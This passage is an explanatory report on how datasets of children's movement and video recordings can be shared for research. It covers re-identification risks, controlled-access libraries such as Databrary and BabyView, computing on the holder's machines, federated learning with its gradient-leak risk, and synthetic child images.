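Suppose a clinic's dataset contains 30 children, five of whom walk with this outward swing, and an attacker knows which five. If the altered skeletons still show the swing, the attacker has at least a 1 in 5 chance of correctly naming the child behind any one of those five records, compared with 1 in 30 without that information. A better anonymiser cannot lower that chance below 1 in 5 while the swing remains visible. If only one child in the clinic has the swing, the attacker can identify her from it.

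The conflict is less severe for a common sign. Thousands of children have irregular strides, so keeping the general irregularity need not reveal who a child is, although the exact sequence of long and short steps might. A method could keep the amount of variation that a doctor measures and change the order of the steps, if the diagnosis does not depend on that order. Researchers must then specify the sign precisely before they train anything, which is not always possible when the dataset is meant for discovering new signs.

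Infants' fidgety movements are particularly difficult to preserve because they are small. An anonymiser that smooths the skeleton could erase them and make a healthy baby look at risk. One that adds new noise to every frame could make an at-risk baby look healthy, because the artificial trembling might pass for fidgety movement. Large corrections are also a concern for gait. MIRAGE moved the legs more than any other part of the body, although some of that displacement may be a steady shift that leaves the timing of the steps intact. Carr and colleagues measured how far joint positions, joint speeds and bone lengths departed from the originals, and whether software could still recognise everyday actions. They did not test whether anyone could still judge an abnormal walk, which is much harder.

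High ratings for naturalness are not enough either. Pantomime's viewers judged whether a movement looked human, so a method could earn a good rating by turning an unusual gait into a normal one, which would be a serious failure for medical data.

A better test would resemble Marschik and colleagues' experiment with blurred faces. Clinicians would assess the same children from the original and the altered skeletons without knowing which recordings belonged together. The researchers would decide beforehand how many changed diagnoses they could accept. The test would also need enough children with the condition. If 95 of 100 babies are healthy and an anonymiser makes every baby look healthy, 95% of the diagnoses stay the same, but clinicians miss all five babies with the condition.

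## How can the data be shared if children remain identifiable?

A laboratory that cannot make its recordings anonymous can still share them through controlled access, where only approved users who accept binding conditions receive the data. It can also let outside researchers train software on the recordings without receiving a copy, or share videos of computer-generated children instead.

### Sending copies to approved researchers

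PInSoRo is a set of recordings of 120 children aged 4 to 8. Researchers from Plymouth University in England filmed them in schools and nurseries as they played at a table with another child or a robot. The parents agreed to let the recordings be shared for academic purposes only. According to PInSoRo's *Accessing the full dataset*, anyone who wants the video and sound must first get approval from their institution's ethics committee. The PInSoRo team checks the approval letter, asks the applicant to send a blank hard drive, and returns it with an encrypted copy of the data.

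The page suggests wording for the ethics application, in which the applicant promises to keep the data on a password-protected server, let only named staff use them and pass no copies to anyone else. The applicant's own ethics committee would normally check these promises and could stop the study if the researcher broke them. But that committee has never dealt with the families. The page also advises applicants to describe the risk as minimal and to expect a quick review, though a careful committee should assess the risk for itself.

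Researchers who need only PInSoRo's skeletons and touchscreen data can use a simpler procedure without ethics approval. PInSoRo calls these data "anonymised", but the evidence on recognition from movement does not support that label. A simpler procedure is still reasonable because a skeleton shows much less than a video, but recipients should at least promise not to try to identify anyone.

The catalogue entry for *Pose-estimated 3D data of infant spontaneous activity from Helsinki and Pisa* (2024) offers infants' pose data on request, together with each baby's age in days, a label for neurological outcome and the trained models. Restricting the models as well as the pose data is sensible, since a model can sometimes reveal who was in its training data. However, the entry does not set out what recipients must promise, who checks on them or what happens after a breach, so a parent reading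 it could not tell how well the data are protected.

Researchers who want access to ChildLens, the vest-camera recordings from German homes, apply to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. Its research team reviews requests and manages access, so the arrangement does not depend on one scientist staying in the job. Suffo and colleagues do not give the conditions for recipients or any penalties. They report that parents agreed to the publication of "anonymized data", yet the dataset contains video and sound from inside the families' homes, and the paper describes no editing of faces or voices. The children's privacy therefore depends mainly on the restriction on access.

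Some teams limit what they share. *ASD-FEAT* (2026), a dataset for predicting autism risk, will release frame-by-frame labels and measurements computed from infants' videos, but not the videos. The repository Zenodo will handle access instead of the study team.

### Databrary and the BabyView recordings

Databrary, a restricted video library at New York University, is built for recordings that identify people. Its *Ethical Data Sharing* argues that video is often hard to de-identify without making it less useful for research, so the library shares unaltered recordings with a limited group.

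Databrary's *Formal Access Agreement* (2020) requires a researcher's institution to sign before the researcher can join. The institution must confirm that the researcher has ethics training and accept responsibility for what they do. More than 500 institutions had signed. An approved researcher can also give students and staff access to the library, but must set an end date for it.

Each file has one of five release levels:

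| Level | Who can see the file |
|---|---|
| Unknown (permission missing) | People chosen by the researcher who uploaded it |
| Private (the default) | People chosen by the researcher who uploaded it |
| Authorized Users | Approved users of the library, who may not pass it on |
| Learning Audiences | Approved users, who may also show clips in talks and teaching |
| Public | Anyone |

Parents should be careful with "Learning Audiences", because someone may record a lecture that includes their child's clip and put it on YouTube. The name suggests that only people in a lecture hall will see the clip.

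Permission to share a recording is separate from permission to take part, so parents can let a laboratory film their child and still refuse to share the recording. Databrary recommends asking for permission to share after the session, when parents know what the camera has recorded, and its *Data Sharing Release* states that they do not have to agree. Other people in the recording, including research staff, must also give permission.

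BabyView, the head-camera project, distributes its recordings through Databrary. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes a first release of 868 hours from 31 families. Parents could mark a video for deletion while recording, and could retract any part of it during the following six months. The team held back the release until that period had passed for every video. This is a good safeguard because it gives parents time to remember a private moment, such as an argument in the kitchen, and retract it before anyone outside the project can download it. The second release has 1,428 hours, according to the BabyView project's *Dataset*.

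Users promise to store downloads securely, use them only for non-commercial research or education, and not redistribute them. Databrary's *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2020) also forbid linking recordings to other data in ways that could identify someone. That would rule out comparing a BabyView child's recordings with a nursery's captioned videos.

### Who enforces the promises?

Databrary leaves most of the checking to researchers' institutions. They must report suspected violations, and their ethics boards decide which uses need approval. Databrary can cut off a researcher or a whole institution, temporarily or permanently. The threat of losing access gives a university with many child-development researchers some reason to comply. But cutting off access does not recover a leaked video, and Databrary says it cannot guarantee that it can retrieve data others have already received.

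Other holders control each request more tightly than Databrary, whose agreement opens every dataset that has been shared with authorised users, for many different purposes. The Child Mind Institute (CMI), a US charity, reviews requests itself, requires the signature of an official at the applicant's institution, and makes collaborators at other organisations apply separately. This takes longer, but the holder knows who has the data, so it can act when a participant withdraws. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of recordings for detecting faked video, plans to log every recipient, notify them of withdrawals and require them to delete that person's data. Holders of children's data could use the same procedure, since nothing in it is specific to adults.

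The ban on identifying people also forbids researchers who download BabyView from measuring whether software can recognise the children, even if their aim is to protect them. Libraries should let approved teams run such tests, because few other people have the recordings needed.

Older agreements also fit machine learning poorly. Databrary's terms prohibit copying the data further but ask users to share new "data products" made from them. The terms do not specify whether a trained model counts as a data product. Publishing a model that had memorised part of a recording could satisfy the request to share but break the ban on copying. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, which concerns health data from adults, explicitly requires a trained model's outputs to follow the same rules on minimum group sizes as other published results.

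A researcher who uploads a clip to an online AI service, such as a chatbot, for labelling also shares it with a company that never signed the agreement. QDR, a repository for qualitative research, prohibits this for its controlled data in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)* unless the system is verifiably isolated from the internet. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), which tests how well AI understands young children's nonverbal behaviour, followed a similar rule for videos from FIND, a programme for families. It did not run closed AI models from outside companies on these videos, and it released neither the videos nor their labels.

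Companies can also be involved openly. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) set a challenge in which entrants must train AI models only on BabyView. Most of the researchers work at Meta, and the others include Stanford scientists who helped create the dataset. Their own BabyView models scored 50.5% and 53.6% on a language test where guessing gives 50%. A shared set of recordings is very useful to science because everyone can see that the problem remains unsolved and compare new methods fairly. But a parent who pictured a university psychologist watching the film might not have expected a technology company to train models on it. The ban on commercial use prevents Meta from selling the recordings, but it is less clear how it would apply to a product that only benefited from what the researchers learned.

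### Working on the holder's computers

If a hospital has films of 300 babies and an outside team wants to train a classifier on them, the hospital can run the team's program on its own computers instead of sending out copies. The team may view the films through a remote connection, or it may see none of them and test its program beforehand on artificial data. It promises not to photograph the screen or try to identify anyone, and hospital staff inspect each result before releasing it. If the team breaks the rules, the hospital can close the team's account at once and has no complete copy of the films to recover.

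Results can still reveal something about a child. Suppose a researcher obtains the average step time of a class of 25 children, 0.450 seconds, and later obtains the average for the same class without one girl, 0.448 seconds. Her own step time follows:

25 × 0.450 − 24 × 0.448 = 0.498 seconds

Both averages cover plenty of children, so a rule on minimum group size would allow them. Staff therefore have to compare each request with earlier ones, which takes time and skill, and decide whether to release the finished model. This work is the main reason a small laboratory might prefer to send out copies of the data.

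### Federated learning: moving the model

No single hospital may have enough children. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its recordings, and a coordinator sends all of them the same model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own children and returns the changed weights. The coordinator then averages them, giving more influence to hospitals with more data:

new weight = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

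where nₖ is the number of children at hospital k, n is the total and wₖ is that hospital's version of the weight. With 100, 60 and 40 children, and weights of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, the result is:

0.50 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.41

The coordinator sends out the new model and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. Staff at each hospital see only that hospital's recordings, and the coordinator sees none.

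The returned numbers can still reveal a recording. Suppose a unit in the model's first layer multiplies each input coordinate x by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called the bias. If the hospital trains on a single skeleton, the gradient for a weight is δ × x and the gradient for the bias is δ, where δ depends on the model's error. The coordinator can therefore recover the coordinates of every joint by dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient. For example, if the gradients for a coordinate of the child's knee are 0.12 and 0.40, that coordinate was exactly 0.30.

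In practice, training mixes many clips and takes several steps before a hospital sends out an update, which makes reconstruction much harder. A clinic with only a few children gets less protection from this mixing. Hospitals can add protection with secure aggregation, which encrypts their updates so that the coordinator learns only the total. They can also use differential privacy, which limits how much any child can influence the update and adds random noise, though this tends to reduce accuracy most when there are few children. Differential privacy can limit leaks from the finished model too, which secure aggregation does not address.

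The hospitals should inspect the coordinator's code before running it and agree on what the coordinator may do with the updates. They can leave the project after a breach, but they cannot take back updates they have already sent. The federated study of infant movement mentioned earlier used skeletons that were already public, so it did not put any hospital's private recordings at risk.

### Can generated children replace real ones?

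Zeng's Synthetic-Child project avoids filming children for its training set. Zeng posed a 3D model of a child's body in ten sitting positions at a desk, such as upright or slumped forward, and varied the joint angles at random. An image generator, FLUX.1 Dev, then turned each pose into a realistic picture. Each joint's position was known from the pose, so nobody had to mark it by hand. After about 100 faulty pictures were removed, 11,900 remained.

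Training on these pictures raised average precision on the four real children from 58.7 to 71.2. A second program, which identified posture from the keypoints, was right 86.8% of the time on the same children. Zeng keeps their photographs private, which protects the children but prevents other researchers from rerunning the test on the original pictures. Zeng says that keypoints without the images may be available on request. To test their own software, other researchers would need photographs of different children, or Zeng could run the software on the private set and report the scores.

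Zeng's description of the training pipeline as needing no real photographs of children is true of the pictures Zeng collected, but probably not of the tools. Zeng credits the image generator's realism to its "billion-scale training corpus" without saying whether it included children. A generator that can produce a convincing eight-year-old at a desk was almost certainly trained on photographs of children, and the LAION-5B investigation showed how such photographs can enter training data without the families' knowledge. The pose-estimation software was also trained on ordinary photographs of people before the generated ones, and precision fell to 65.3 without that earlier training. Synthetic-Child therefore avoids photographing more children, but may still depend on photographs of children whose parents were never asked.

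Generated data also contain only what somebody knew to include. Zeng could describe a slumped posture in advance, but nobody can pose a digital baby to show an early sign of cerebral palsy that doctors have not yet discovered. A generator trained on real infants' movements might reproduce such a sign, but it might also reproduce one infant's movements closely enough to identify the child.

### Is wider sharing worth the loss of control?

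The scientific case for sharing is strong because other teams can check a published result only by testing it on the same or comparable data. Long and colleagues explain that most earlier head-camera studies of children had not obtained consent for broad sharing, so many major datasets could not be reanalysed. The largest dataset available before BabyView covered only three children, all with academic parents. When a dataset cannot be shared, the next team has to film more children to answer a similar question.

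The case for sharing is stronger for rare conditions. If a disorder affects one baby in 500, a hospital that films 1,000 babies a year will record about two who have it. Twenty such hospitals would record about 40, which might be enough to begin testing a classifier. Unless hospitals share data in some form, software for these children may never be reliable.

Against this, every extra copy is another chance of a leak. Suppose each institution with a copy has a 0.1% chance of losing control of it in a given year, independently of the others. With ten copies, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. With 500, it is:

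1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The 0.1% figure is invented, and few datasets would reach 500 institutions. Still, sharing with many recipients carries a risk even if each one is careful. The child bears most of the harm from a leak, while the benefits of sharing go mainly to researchers and future patients. HomeBank, an archive of children's daily sound recordings, recommends telling families that wider sharing increases both the risk to their privacy and the value of their data to science.

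Many of the benefits of sharing do not require many copies of the data. A team that wants to check a published accuracy figure can send its program to the holder. Hospitals studying a rare disorder can use federated learning if each has enough children to make reconstruction difficult, or pool their films at one trusted hospital if they do not. Sending out video makes most sense when people have to watch it, for example to study how a mother and baby respond to each other. Even then, ten approved laboratories can do a great deal of research, and the holder can still contact them all if a family withdraws consent.
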